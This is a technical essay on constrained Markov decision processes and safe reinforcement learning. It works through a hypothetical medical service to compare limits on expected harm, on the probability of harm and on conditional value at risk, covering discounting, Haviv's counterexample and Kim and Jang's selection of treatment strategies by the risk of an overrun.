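Suppose the service has two treatments. The safe one gives a benefit of 1 and has no risk of death. The risky one gives a benefit of 3 and has a 0.4% risk of death. All the patients look alike. The average risk of death must be at most 0.1%, which is the same as E[C] ≤ 0.1 if a death counts as C = 100.

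If a share q of the patients gets the risky treatment, the mean benefit is 1 + 2q and the expected harm is 0.4q. The limit holds when q is at most a quarter. The best policy picks a quarter of the patients at random and gives them the risky treatment, for a mean benefit of 1.5. Without random selection, patients who look alike must all get the same treatment. Giving them all the risky one would exceed the limit, so they would all get the safe one, for a mean benefit of 1.

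The Lagrangian for this example is 1 + 2q − λ(0.4q − 0.1). When λ is below 5, the expression rises with q, so the best choice is to give everyone the risky treatment, and when λ is above 5, it falls with q, so the best choice is to give it to nobody. When λ is 5, the terms in q cancel and the expression equals 1.5 for every q.

So even a designer who knew the right multiplier, and trained the system on the reward r − 5c, could end up with a policy that gives everyone the risky treatment and kills about 400 of the 100,000 patients instead of 100. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. To reach a policy that gives the risky treatment to a quarter of patients, the training has to keep adjusting λ as the policy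 changes.

The multiplier also measures how much benefit the limit gives up to prevent one more death. Permitting one more death would allow 250 more people to take the risky treatment, each of whom would gain 2 units of benefit, for a total of 500. Designers who set the limit at 0.1% have accepted that trade-off at the margin, whether or not anyone calculated it. If a better drug raised the benefit from 3 to 5, the same limit would mean giving up 1,000 units of benefit to prevent a death.

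Choosing treatments at random is hard to defend to patients. The blog post says that randomisation is "just too hard to sell" in many applications because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Storing the pseudorandom numbers would let an auditor reproduce each draw, but it would not give a patient who asks why she got the risky drug a reason specific to her.

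Banning lotteries altogether makes it much harder to find a policy that meets the limits. Suppose each state is a town and each action is a one-way road to another town, so that a policy without lotteries picks one road out of each town. The designers could write a limit that a policy meets only if it first returns to its starting town after exactly as many steps as there are towns, which requires visiting every town once. Finding such a round trip is a known NP-hard problem, so checking whether any lottery-free policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard too.

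An optimal policy usually needs little randomisation. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. With a single limit, that policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

Suppose the service can recognise the 20% of patients who would gain 6 from the risky treatment, while the rest would gain only 2.25, which keeps the average at 3. The limit still allows a quarter of all patients to take it. The best policy gives it to everyone in the first group and to one in sixteen of the others, chosen by lot, for a mean benefit of about 2.06. To avoid a lottery, the service could give it only to the first group and still have a mean benefit of 2. In practice, better information about who benefits removes most of the need to draw lots, and replacing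 the remaining lottery with the safer treatment reduces the mean benefit only slightly.

### How other patients affect the limit

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best for every mix of starting states. With a limit on expected harm, the best policy may depend on who else is in the population. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best probability of taking the restricted action changes with the share of cases that start in each state.

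Enrolling people who face no risk can allow a service to expose its existing patients to more risk. Suppose the service also enrols 100,000 healthy people who need no treatment and are at no risk. The limit of 0.1% then allows 200 expected deaths instead of 100, so half of the original patients can receive the risky treatment instead of a quarter, even though neither their illness nor the drug has changed. The designers should therefore define the population in the text of the limit, for example as the people who need a treatment decision.

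### Deaths and side effects in one total

Policies 1 and 2 both have an expected harm of 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 allows 10,000 temporary side effects, 100 deaths, or any mixture with the same total harm. If a new drug ended the side effects but killed 100 people, and had a slightly higher reward, training would lead the system to switch to it.

*SteinGate* (2026) describes the general problem that a policy can meet the limit on average by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. The limit still restricts rare harm somewhat. Since C is never negative, the probability that it reaches x can be at most d/x. With d = 0.1, at most 0.1% of patients can die when a death counts as 100, and at most 0.02% can suffer the kind of death that counts as 500 in Policy 3. Policy 3 fails because its expected harm of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.1.

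One reply is that the designers chose a bad weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that a different measure of severity gives a different measure of risk. A common measure, the number of deaths, gives a side effect a weight of zero. The designers could instead keep the side effect's weight at 1 and multiply the weights of the two kinds of death by 100.

| Policy | Expected harm with a death at 100 | Expected harm with a death at 10,000 | Expected deaths among 100,000 |
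|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

With the new weights, a limit of 0.1 allows only Policy 1. This resolves the complaint about Policies 1 and 2, but the two harms are still interchangeable, at a rate of 10,000 side effects to one death. A policy with one expected death and no side effects reaches the limit, as does a policy with 10,000 side effects and no deaths.

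A separate limit on expected deaths prevents the system from trading more deaths for fewer side effects. For example, the service could allow at most 10,000 expected side effects and, independently, at most 10 expected deaths. Since a person dies at most once, the expected number of deaths per person equals the probability of death, so the second limit is also a simple chance constraint. If designers can name the severe harm in advance, limiting its expected number gives much of the protection of a probability limit without the extra computation.

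Separate limits also have weaknesses. A limit that counts all deaths equally does not distinguish Policy 2 from Policy 3, although the deaths under Policy 3 follow long suffering. The designers could add separate limits for those deaths, for permanent disability and for other harms, but somebody would have to justify the number chosen for each, and any harm left off the list would have no limit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists misspecified costs and rare extreme events as the main weaknesses of expected-cost methods. No choice of weights or categories can distinguish Policies 2, 4 and 5.

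A limit on expected harm allows the harm to happen but restricts how often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes constraints as a way to separate "what we want" from "what must not happen", which is too strong for this kind of limit.

Designers can also give extra weight to harm that accumulates in one person, by replacing C with a function h(C) that rises faster for large totals and limiting E[h(C)]. *SteinGate* takes this approach. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises only the cost above a budget, after finding that an agent with a mean cost just below the budget often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The limit is still on an expectation, but the system now has to include each patient's running total in its state, which a limit on E[C] doesn't require.

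### Discounting future deaths

The definition of C leaves out the discount factor, but much of the research includes one. Wachi and colleagues define the expected-harm limit with a separate discount factor below 1 for cost, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same. One reason is that an undiscounted sum of costs can grow without bound if the process has no end date.

At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a death at step 300 counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of a death now. With monthly visits, step 300 is 25 years away, and the factor looks harmless because a death at the last of twelve visits still counts for about 90%. If the system adjusts the dose every day, step 300 falls in the tenth month, and the same factor looks absurd. Discounting a daily system at 1% a month requires a factor of about 0.9997.

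Suppose the service limits the discounted risk of death to 0.1% over a year of daily decisions, with a daily discount factor of 0.99. If the risk is the same every day, the true risk can be almost 0.4%, or about 375 deaths per 100,000 patients instead of 100. If the whole risk falls on the last day, the true risk can be 3.9%. The system can therefore meet the limit more easily by choosing drugs whose toxicity appears late, even if they kill more people.

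*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how much a discount weakens a guarantee about the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Its guarantee is exact without a discount. With a discount factor γ, the probability can exceed the permitted level δ by at most order δT(1 − γ), where T is the number of steps, so the excess disappears as γ approaches 1. The paper also gives a correction that restores the original guarantee by tightening the allowance per step. For 365 daily steps with γ = 0.99, the correction cuts the allowance to about a tenth. This protects patients from the late risks but also forbids many policies that were already safe.

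Leaving future harm undiscounted is simpler. The total expected harm is finite for a course of treatment with an end date, and for lifelong treatment the designers can limit the expected harm in each year. The chance that a patient leaves the service is a fact about the patients, so it belongs in the transition probabilities, although a discount would make sense if 1 − γ were that chance at each step, because later harm would be less likely to happen under the service's care.

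### Haviv's counterexample

Even without a discount, a plan can meet a limit on average future risk and then exceed it for some patients once the clinic learns more. Suppose the limit is an average risk of death of 0.1%. The first blood test will show that half the patients have a mild form of the illness, which a harmless drug can treat. The other half have a severe form, and the best drug for it has a 0.2% risk of death. Before the test, a plan to give each group its drug meets the limit. After the test, the 50,000 patients with the severe form know that their risk is twice the limit.

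A doctor who applied the 0.1% limit afresh to one of these patients would have to reject the plan. This conflicts with Bellman's principle, the idea behind dynamic programming that a policy which is best from the start should also be best from every state it leads to. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy can violate this principle when there is a limit on expected frequencies.

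His example goes in the opposite direction from the blood test. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) retells it with probabilities of reaching an unsafe state, which can be read as percentages and applied to patients. Half the patients turn out to have a condition that kills 0.2% of them whatever the service does. The others can have a weak drug with a 0.05% risk of death or a better one with a 0.1% risk. The limit is 0.125%.

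- With the weak drug, the average risk is 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0.05% = 0.125%, which meets the limit.
- With the better drug, it is 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.15%, which does not.

So the second group must take the weak drug, even though a patient in that group, considered alone, could take the better drug and stay under 0.125%. She gets worse treatment because other people are dying of something that neither she nor the service can affect.

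If a service recalculated the best policy at every visit, with the same limit each time, it would give her the better drug after all. The average risk measured from the start would then be 0.15%, which exceeds the service's limit even though each calculation stayed within it.

The problem arises when a process can split into branches that never rejoin. If every patient kept passing through the same states, the long-run average would be the same for all of them. Misra and colleagues point out that many reinforcement-learning papers assume a process that keeps returning to the same states. Medical treatment does not fit this assumption because a patient who dies cannot return to an earlier state.

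The problem is worse in unlikely branches, because they hardly affect the average. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe a person who wants to keep the expected frequency of being broke below 0.3 and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the best plan includes squandering all the winnings. The same can happen in medicine. Suppose the average risk of death among 100,000 patients must stay below 0.1%, and 99.9% of them have a risk of 0.05%. The remaining 100 patients, whose rare complication appears only in June, can then have a 50% risk of death.

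### Replies to Haviv

Haviv favoured a limit that holds on every path. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) defines this as a requirement that the average cost over time stay below a given value with probability one. A policy that meets the requirement from the start also meets it from every state it can reach, so reaching an unlikely state no longer allows the policy to exceed the limit.

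However, Chong and colleagues observe that Haviv's own example has no solution under this rule, because half of the paths lead to a frequency of 0.2 whatever anyone decides. The rule is also useless for limiting deaths. A single patient's path either contains a death or does not, so a limit of 0.1% on every path's average allows no deaths at all. The rule suits harms that recur. For example, "Every patient with diabetes has low blood sugar on at most 3% of days" is a sensible limit that protects each patient rather than the average one.

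Chong and colleagues' own result lets the limit change with the state. They show that the original policy remains optimal at every state it reaches, provided that the limit there takes account of what the other branches use. The remaining limit for a branch is

(overall limit − harm expected in the other branches) / (probability of this branch).

For the patients who can choose a drug in Haviv's example, this gives (0.125% − 0.1%)/0.5 = 0.05%, so the weak drug is the only option. For the severe patients in the blood-test example, it gives (0.1% − 0)/0.5 = 0.2%, which is the risk they face.

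*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) turns a similar idea into a method of calculation by making the remaining allowance part of the state. At each visit, the policy chooses an action and an allowance for every state that might come next. For an expected-harm limit, the harm at this visit plus the average of those allowances must not exceed the current allowance. Dynamic programming then works again, though Misra and colleagues criticize the method for needing more computation.

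It is a much weaker answer to the patient. Severely ill patients are told that their 0.2% risk is within the limit because the limit for people like them is 0.2%, and that the limit is 0.2% because others are at no risk. Chong and colleagues concede that wanting a limit that does not depend on the past is reasonable, and Misra and colleagues reject safety guarantees that change for this reason.

A third approach limits only what a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, Chong and colleagues would leave the unavoidable deaths in the first group out of the limit and apply it to the choice between the two drugs. The patient then gets the better drug whether the service plans from the start or from her own visit. Misra and colleagues also arrive at the better drug, by giving each state its own limit and multiplier. Both solutions satisfy Bellman's principle, but the original average rises to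 0.15%.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that keeps an overall budget for expected harm and also blocks any single action whose harm exceeds a threshold. The method recalculates this threshold from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context.

A fixed cap on the risk that a recommendation adds at any visit seems better for patients than a cap that moves with the budget, because it does not depend on how other patients have fared. With a cap of 0.1% in the blood-test example, the severe patients would need a less risky drug. The expected deaths would fall from 100 to at most 50, but some of the 50,000 would lose part of the benefit. If they would rather accept the 0.2% risk, that is a reason to set a higher cap for severe illness, which the designers can openly defend to the people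 it affects.

### What an expected-harm limit does well

An expected-harm limit works best when a service makes very many decisions whose risks are independent. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the basic arithmetic. If 200 deep-sea divers each face a 0.1% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. A 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills a single person add up to 0.07 expected deaths. This total depends only on each accident's probability and death toll, so it is the same whether or not the two accidents are related.

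Expected harm is easy to divide and combine. A regulator who wants at most 100 expected deaths a year can allow 60 for one service and 40 for another, and each service can plan without knowing what the other does.

When the risks are also independent, the actual number of deaths is close to the expected number. Among a million patients with a 0.1% risk each, the expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32, or roughly 3%. For a service of that size, limiting expected deaths is therefore nearly the same as limiting actual deaths. A health minister choosing between two such services based on the number of deaths can hardly do better than to compare their expected deaths.

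This does not hold for Policy 5, where either everyone dies or nobody does and the average describes neither result.

Small recurring harms can also average out within one person's treatment. A patient whose drug causes nausea on 3% of days, independently from day to day, can expect about eleven bad days in a year and will probably have between five and seventeen, so the average is a rough guide to her own year. A service can use an average risk of death to predict how many patients it will lose, but that average is not a similar guide for an individual patient, who will either survive or die.

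## Limiting the probability of harm

A patient deciding whether to take a drug usually wants to know how likely it is to hurt her. A chance constraint limits that likelihood directly. Chow and colleagues consider this kind of limit particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. The limit also works well for death, which is just as well defined. But when harm comes in degrees or builds up over months, it permits some things few designers would want.

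### Per decision, per course, or past a level

"The risk of harm must be at most 0.1%" can mean three different limits:

- At every decision, the probability that the harm follows is at most 0.1%.
- Over the whole course of treatment, the probability that the harm ever occurs is at most 0.1%.
- Over the whole course, the probability that a person's total harm C reaches a level x is at most 0.1%.

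A limit on the risk of each decision can allow a much higher total risk when a person faces many decisions. If a patient faces a 0.1% risk at each of 50 decisions, her probability of avoiding harm is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, so her overall risk is about 4.9%. The same limit allows a risk of 1.2% over twelve monthly visits and 31% over a year of daily doses. A service that switched from monthly to daily decisions could therefore multiply the permitted yearly risk by about 26 without changing the limit.

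Those figures assume that each decision carries a 0.1% risk for a patient who has not yet been harmed. If the limit holds only on average across patients, and the harm is a reaction that can recur, the share of patients harmed depends on whether the same ones react each time. After 50 decisions, it is 0.1% if the same patients react every time and 5% if different patients do.

Designers can turn a limit on the whole course into limits per decision by dividing it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so a cap of 0.002% at each of 50 decisions keeps the total at or below 0.1% however the risks are related. But the cap rules out a single procedure with a 0.05% risk, even for a patient who would face no other risk all year. A limit on the whole course would allow that procedure, because it lets the system take risks where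 they do the most good.

The clinic has to set the limit once for the whole course and count the risk from every visit against it. If it allows a new 0.1% at each monthly visit, the twelve allowances again add up to 1.2%.

### Why a limit on the risk of death is an expected-cost limit

Let N be the number of times a person enters a harmful state. When N is 0 the harm has not occurred, and when it has occurred N is at least 1. So the indicator of "the harm occurred" (1 if it did, 0 if not) is never larger than N, and taking expectations gives

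P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

If the harm can happen only once, N is either 0 or 1 and the two sides are equal. For death this means

P(death) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ],

where c(s, a) is the chance that a living patient in state s who receives action a dies before the next visit, and is zero for a patient who has already died. A limit on the probability of death is therefore a constrained MDP with an undiscounted cost of 1 for each death. The linear program and the multiplier carry over unchanged, and so do the lotteries and Haviv's problem with unlikely branches.

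A death must be counted only once, when it happens, but a common form of the limit can count it again at every later step. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare two limits. The first requires a probability of at least 1 − δ that every step of the course is safe. The second requires the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most δ. They prove, by adding up probabilities as above, that any policy that meets the second limit also meets the first. But the second counts every step spent in an unsafe state. If "dead" is a state in the model, a patient who is dead from the first of twelve visits adds 12 to the count, and one who dies just before the last adds 1. With δ = 0.1%, a risk that falls entirely at the start would have to stay below about 0.008%. The limit on unsafe steps is cautious, and the best reward achievable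 under it is never higher than under the limit on probability.

The expected number of harms also exceeds the probability of harm when harm recurs. Suppose 1% of patients with diabetes each have ten severe episodes of low blood sugar in a year and the rest have none. The expected number of episodes per patient is 0.1, ten times the probability of having at least one. To limit the probability exactly, the designers can add to the state a yes-or-no entry for whether the patient has had an episode, and assign a cost of 1 to the first episode only. The problem is then a constrained MDP again, with twice as many states.

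Chen and Paternain still see a use for counting steps, because when a system learns from trial courses, estimates of how a policy change affects the probability of a wholly safe course are very noisy, especially when courses are long. Their compromise limits the expected number of stretches of consecutive steps that contain an unsafe step. It suits harm that persists better than harm that comes and goes. With twelve visits and stretches of six, a patient who is dead from the first visit counts seven times, instead of the twelve times she would if single steps were counted. But a patient whose only bad visit is her sixth counts six times, because that visit falls inside six of the seven stretches, while both of the simpler limits would count it once.

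### Harm that adds up

The third limit, P(C ≥ x) ≤ δ, covers harm that accumulates, such as nerve damage that worsens with every cycle of chemotherapy. No set of limits on single visits can replace it. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove this with two strategies, which can be read as treatment plans. Each plan lasts two visits and has an even chance of causing one unit of harm at each visit. The first plan uses one coin toss for both visits, so the total harm C is 0 or 2, while the second uses a separate toss for each visit. A doctor looking at either visit alone could not tell the plans apart, and the expected total harm is 1 under both. But the chance that C reaches 2 is a half under the first plan and a quarter under the second. If the plans lasted twelve visits, the chance of harm at every visit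 would still be a half under the first but about 0.02% under the second.

Kim and Jang also describe a method by Liu and colleagues for learning treatment rules with a separate risk limit at every stage. The method requires the risk at each stage to depend only on the most recent treatment. This holds for a rash that appears soon after a new drug, but not for poisoning that builds up over several treatments.

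Designers usually enlarge the state to a pair (s, y), where s is the patient's medical state and y is the total harm so far. The model assigns a cost of 1 the first time y reaches x. The expected value of that cost is P(C ≥ x), so limiting this probability also gives a constrained MDP. If harm comes in whole numbers and x is 50, y needs only 51 values: 0 to 49 and "50 or more". A model with 1,000 medical states then grows to 51,000 states. A quantity that varies continuously, such as a radiation dose, needs a grid. Rounding every harm up to the next grid point keeps the policy within the limit but excludes some policies that would have met it.

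Haskell and Jain published a method for the known-model case in 2015. According to Kim and Jang, the method minimises the expected total cost while limiting the probability that the total is too high. They describe it as solving this problem with a linear program over occupation measures, which are frequencies like x_t(s, a) in the program for expected harm. According to *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Haskell and Jain combine a discrete grid with further simplifications, including merging states, to obtain approximately optimal policies.

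Chow and colleagues learn from sampled courses of treatment instead, which suits problems too large for a linear program. Their policy is a formula with adjustable parameters θ, and they attach a multiplier to the probability. In the notation used here, they look for

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ of { J(θ) − λ (P(C ≥ x) − δ) }.

The algorithm runs the current policy through many courses and records the reward and whether C reached x. It uses these results to estimate which small change in θ would raise the expression in braces, then makes that change. It raises λ if more courses reached x than the limit allows, lowers it if fewer did, and repeats the process. Chow and colleagues prove that this converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change in θ improves. They assume that every course ends within a fixed time and that some policy stays strictly below the limit. With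 δ at 0.1%, only about one course in a thousand gives the system an example of what it must avoid, so learning requires a great many courses.

### Same probability, different harm

Policies 2 and 3 have the same 0.1% probability of causing harm at or above any given level up to 100. A chance constraint set at such a level therefore either allows both or forbids both, even though the harm is five times worse under Policy 3.

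Applying the limit can also lead to choosing the worse of two options. The table shows whether the first three policies and three invented ones meet the limit P(C ≥ 50) ≤ 0.1%.

| Option | P(C ≥ 50) | Allowed? | Expected harm | Expected excess over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1% | yes | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Policy 3 | 0.1% | yes | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Harm 50 to 0.2% of people | 0.2% | no | 0.1 | 0 |
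| Harm 1,000 to 0.1% of people | 0.1% | yes | 1 | 0.95 |
| Harm 49 to everyone | 0 | yes | 49 | 0 |

The limit rejects an option that does a harm of 50 to each of 200 people in 100,000, but accepts one that does a harm of 1,000 to each of 100 people, even though the second option's expected harm is ten times as large. In the last row, every patient suffers a harm just below the level, yet the probability of reaching the level is zero. Policies 4 and 5 would have the same entries as Policy 2 because the limit here is pooled.

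A limit on the probability of harm above a given level does not restrict how severe that harm can be. This matters when the harm scale has several steps above the level, because a system trained to maximise reward will cause more severe harm within the limit wherever that increases reward. It doesn't matter when death is the only harm counted, since all such outcomes are equally bad.

### After a patient has passed the level

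The enlarged state shows what the system learns to do with a patient who has already suffered more than x. Harm is never negative, so her total cannot fall back below the level, and the system has already paid its cost of 1. From then on the equation for the best action is

V_t(s, y) = max over a of { γᵗ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′, y′) } for y ≥ x,

where the sum runs over the patient's possible next conditions. The multiplier λ no longer appears. This is the equation for a system with no limit on harm at all.

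Suppose a patient suffers permanent kidney damage in March, which counts as a harm of 60, above the level of 50. For the rest of the year, the limit gives the system no reason to prefer a safe drug for her over one with a 5% risk of death and a slightly higher reward. The reward may protect her if it gives enough weight to survival, but the designers separated harm from reward so that her safety would not depend on that weight.

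Patients just below the level have a different problem, because the limit can favor a treatment with much higher expected harm. If the level is 50 and a man's total is 45, a treatment that will certainly add 10 takes him past the level. A treatment with an even chance of adding nothing or adding 1,000 takes him past it only half the time. The limit therefore favors the second treatment, though its expected further harm is 500 instead of 10.

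### Investors under a value-at-risk limit

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) found the same behaviour in a market. They worked out the best plan for an investor who wants to be as well off as possible at a future date but must have a probability of at most α of ending below a floor. The investor can trade continuously and buy insurance against any outcome. They compared him with an investor who has no limit and with one who must never end below the floor.

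Under the best plan, the investor divides possible futures into three groups. In the good ones, he behaves like someone without a limit. In the middling ones, he insures himself and ends exactly at the floor. He leaves the worst ones, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured because insurance against them is the most expensive. Insuring the middling futures takes money from the other two groups, so in the worst futures he is poorer than he would have been without a limit. He also never ends only slightly below the floor.

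When an investor with a limit is doing badly but could still reach the floor, he puts more of his wealth into shares than an investor without a limit would, hoping to get back above it. The gamble with the man at 45 has the same logic.

In Basak and Shapiro's worked cases, losses in the worst futures were only 1% to 10% larger under a probability limit than with no limit. The larger differences in their paper come from comparing the probability limit with a limit on the expected loss below the floor. Losses under the probability limit were often two to ten times those under the expected-loss limit. For instance, an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a permitted probability of 5% lost almost twice as much in the worst futures as he would have with expected loss capped at 1% of his starting wealth. These results suggest that a probability limit does little for the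 worst cases and may make them slightly worse, while a limit that accounts for the size of losses improves them considerably.

The argument also applies to a health service when protecting one patient uses resources that another needs, such as nursing time. With 100,000 patients and a limit of 0.1%, the service can let 100 of them pass the level of severe harm. It can comply using the fewest resources by choosing the 100 whose severe harm would take the most resources to prevent and giving their monitoring to the others. If the service can recognise these patients in advance, this is Policy 4 with no upper limit on how severely they are harmed. A per-person limit would prevent this.

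### Several levels, or a limit on the excess

Designers can set limits at more than one level. They might allow at most 10% of patients to reach harm 1, at most 0.1% to reach 50 and at most 0.01% to reach 500. Policies 1 and 2 meet all three limits, and Policy 3 fails the last. The limit at 500 gives the system a reason to protect the patient with damaged kidneys, since she has not yet reached that level. The running total must go up to 500 instead of 50, which makes the enlarged model about ten times as big. Once a patient reaches the highest level, the limits give the system no reason to prevent further harm to her, so that level should be the worst harm on the scale.

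This approach can be extended to set a limit at every level. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, study a requirement that the results be at least as good as a benchmark for everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk. For harm, this means that the expected excess over every level must be no larger than under some reference treatment. They show that such requirements are linear in the occupation measures, so a linear program can find the best policy. However, their result concerns how rewards are distributed over time in a process that never ends. A limit on each patient's total harm would still require the running total to be included in the state.

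It is simpler to add a single limit on the expected excess, E[(C − x)⁺] ≤ e, which is close to the rule Basak and Shapiro recommend. The last column of the table shows its effect at x = 50. With e = 0.1, Policy 2 passes, while Policy 3 and the option with harm 1,000 fail. Every unit of harm beyond 50 counts toward the limit, so the system has an incentive to avoid further harm to patients who are already past that level.

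The expected excess is still an average, so one patient who passes the level by 950 counts the same as 95 who pass it by 10. It also does not count the harm from the option that does harm 49 to everyone, so the designers would need a limit on expected harm or a lower level to rule that option out. CVaR, the subject of the next section, combines a level and the excess over it in one number.

### Choosing among fixed strategies by the risk of an overrun

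Kim and Jang's August 2026 paper tests a whole-course probability limit in a setting that many services would recognise. The service has a short list of standing strategies, such as the rungs of a treatment ladder, and records of people who received various treatments. For each strategy, an analyst estimates the outcome and the full distribution of the total cost C. The rule discards every strategy whose probability of exceeding a budget B, P(C > B), is above a tolerance ε. It then picks the remaining strategy with the best outcome, or reports that none qualifies.

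Because the method scores each strategy as a whole, it needs no running total. Scoring this way probably also makes the recklessness described above less likely, since nobody has trained the strategies to exploit the limit. However, the estimates are reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the patient's prospects, which no analysis of the same records can confirm.

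Kim and Jang compared their rule mainly with a simpler one that requires only the average cost to be within the budget. They could calculate the true result of every strategy in four of their five test settings. Of these four, the sepsis and tumour settings are simulators, the third uses real intensive-care records of 3,000 patients with simulated outcomes, and the fourth uses data on wear in jet engines. The table gives averages over a range of budgets, with ε at 20% and random errors of 15% in the estimates. An overrun means the chosen strategy's true average cost was above the budget. The last two columns give the outcome lost, in percentage points, compared with the best strategy whose average cost is within the budget.

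| Test | What C counts | Overruns, average rule | Overruns, probability rule | Outcome lost, average rule | Outcome lost, probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | treatments | 8.0% | 0.00% | 2.5 | 16.9 |
| Tumour | doses | 15.2% | 0.02% | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| Intensive care | doses | 7.3% | 0.00% | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| Engines | crew-hours | 5.3% | 0.21% | 0.4 | 9.5 |

The near-zero overruns are less impressive than they look, because a strategy that exceeds the budget in at most a fifth of cases will seldom exceed it on average. Kim and Jang switch to a fairer measure, the share of individual courses that exceed the budget. In the sepsis simulator with a budget of 12 treatments, that share was 42.7% under the average rule and 12.6% under the probability rule. Twelve of the 21 strategies stayed within the budget on average, but five of those twelve exceeded it more than a fifth of the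 time.

At that budget and tolerance, this control lowered survival by 26.6 percentage points compared with the best strategy that kept the average within the budget. Tightening ε to 2% widened the gap to 46.4 points, and loosening it to 50% narrowed it to 2.5 points.

The fifth test used real outcomes from a trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Each day, notifications were sent or withheld at random. C counted the notifications, and the outcome was use of the app in the following hour. With a budget of 15 notifications, the two rules led to almost the same use of the app, 2.66 and 2.63 on the study's scale. The estimated chance of exceeding the budget was 14.9% under the average rule and 11.5% under the probability rule, both below the 20% tolerance. The main difference was that the estimate for the average rule varied far more when Kim and Jang resampled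 the participants.

They also prove how far sampling error can loosen the limit. With n independent observations of the total cost for each of G strategies, every strategy that the rule admits satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

P(C > B) ≤ ε + √( ln(2G/η) / (2n) ).

For the app, n = 349, G = 17 and η = 5%, so the added term is about 0.10 and a tolerance of 20% guarantees only a limit of about 30%. Under a second bound, the chosen strategy's outcome is almost as good as that of the best strategy that would meet a tolerance tightened by a similar margin. Both bounds grow very slowly with the number of strategies. Going from 50 to 10,000 strategies raises the added term by a factor of only 1.3.

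These guarantees are of little use for rare severe harm. With 17 strategies, the formula requires about 3.3 million observations of each to bring the added term down to 0.1%. The companion result compares the choice with strategies whose risk is below ε minus the margin. No strategy qualifies when ε is 0.1% and the margin is 10%, because risk cannot be negative. A simulator can supply millions of courses, but it must then model the tail accurately. Better tests for rare events exist, and they belong in a discussion of how to check a limit.

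Errors in the model can also make the probability rule fail. In the sepsis test, random errors of up to 30% never led the rule to select a strategy with an average over budget. When the estimates were also 30% too low, it selected such a strategy in 0.7% of cases, and when they were 50% too low, in 33%. With the intensive-care records and a simple regression model, the rule failed in 12% to 15% of its recommendations. The model was only about 5% too low on average because its errors, which ranged from 28% too low for some strategies to 79% too high for another, mostly cancelled out. The selected strategy's true chance of going over the budget reached 32%, which was above the tolerance of 20% but just below the guaranteed ceiling of 33%.

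In all five tests, C counts something used up or administered, which is not always harmful. An extra crew-hour, for example, harms nobody. In the sepsis simulator, C is the number of treatments, and the harm is recorded separately, as patient deaths. A probability limit on treatments there led to more deaths. The paper's closest example of a harm measure is cumulative exposure, as with a lifetime dose limit. Kim and Jang recommend CVaR for that case because the injury grows with the size of the overrun. They decline to put a tail limit on survival because a yes-or-no outcome has no tail to measure. To limit deaths in such a system, designers would count a death as 1 and limit the expected value, which is the probability of death. They would keep a separate budget for the number of treatments.

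## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats a patient whose harm barely passes the severe level the same as one whose harm far exceeds it. A limit on conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, accounts for the size of the harm by capping the average harm in the worst share α of outcomes. How well this protects the few patients who suffer rare severe harm depends mostly on α. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as death, the limit often adds nothing to limits on expected harm and probability.

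### How the formula works

The general formula for CVaR is

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E[(C − ν)⁺] }.

The expectation averages the amount by which harm exceeds a trial level ν over all patients. Dividing by α makes this an average over only the worst-off fraction α of patients, and adding ν puts back the part of their harm below the trial level.

Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > ν)/α times that amount. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a share α of patients have C above ν, and it stops falling at the VaR. This is why Rockafellar and Uryasev's method calculates the VaR in the process.

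If any ν at all brings the expression down to d or less, the limit holds. So CVaR_α(C) ≤ d is the same as requiring, for some ν,

E[(C − ν)⁺] ≤ α(d − ν).

This is a limit on expected excess, like the one that can supplement a chance constraint, except that the calculation chooses the level.

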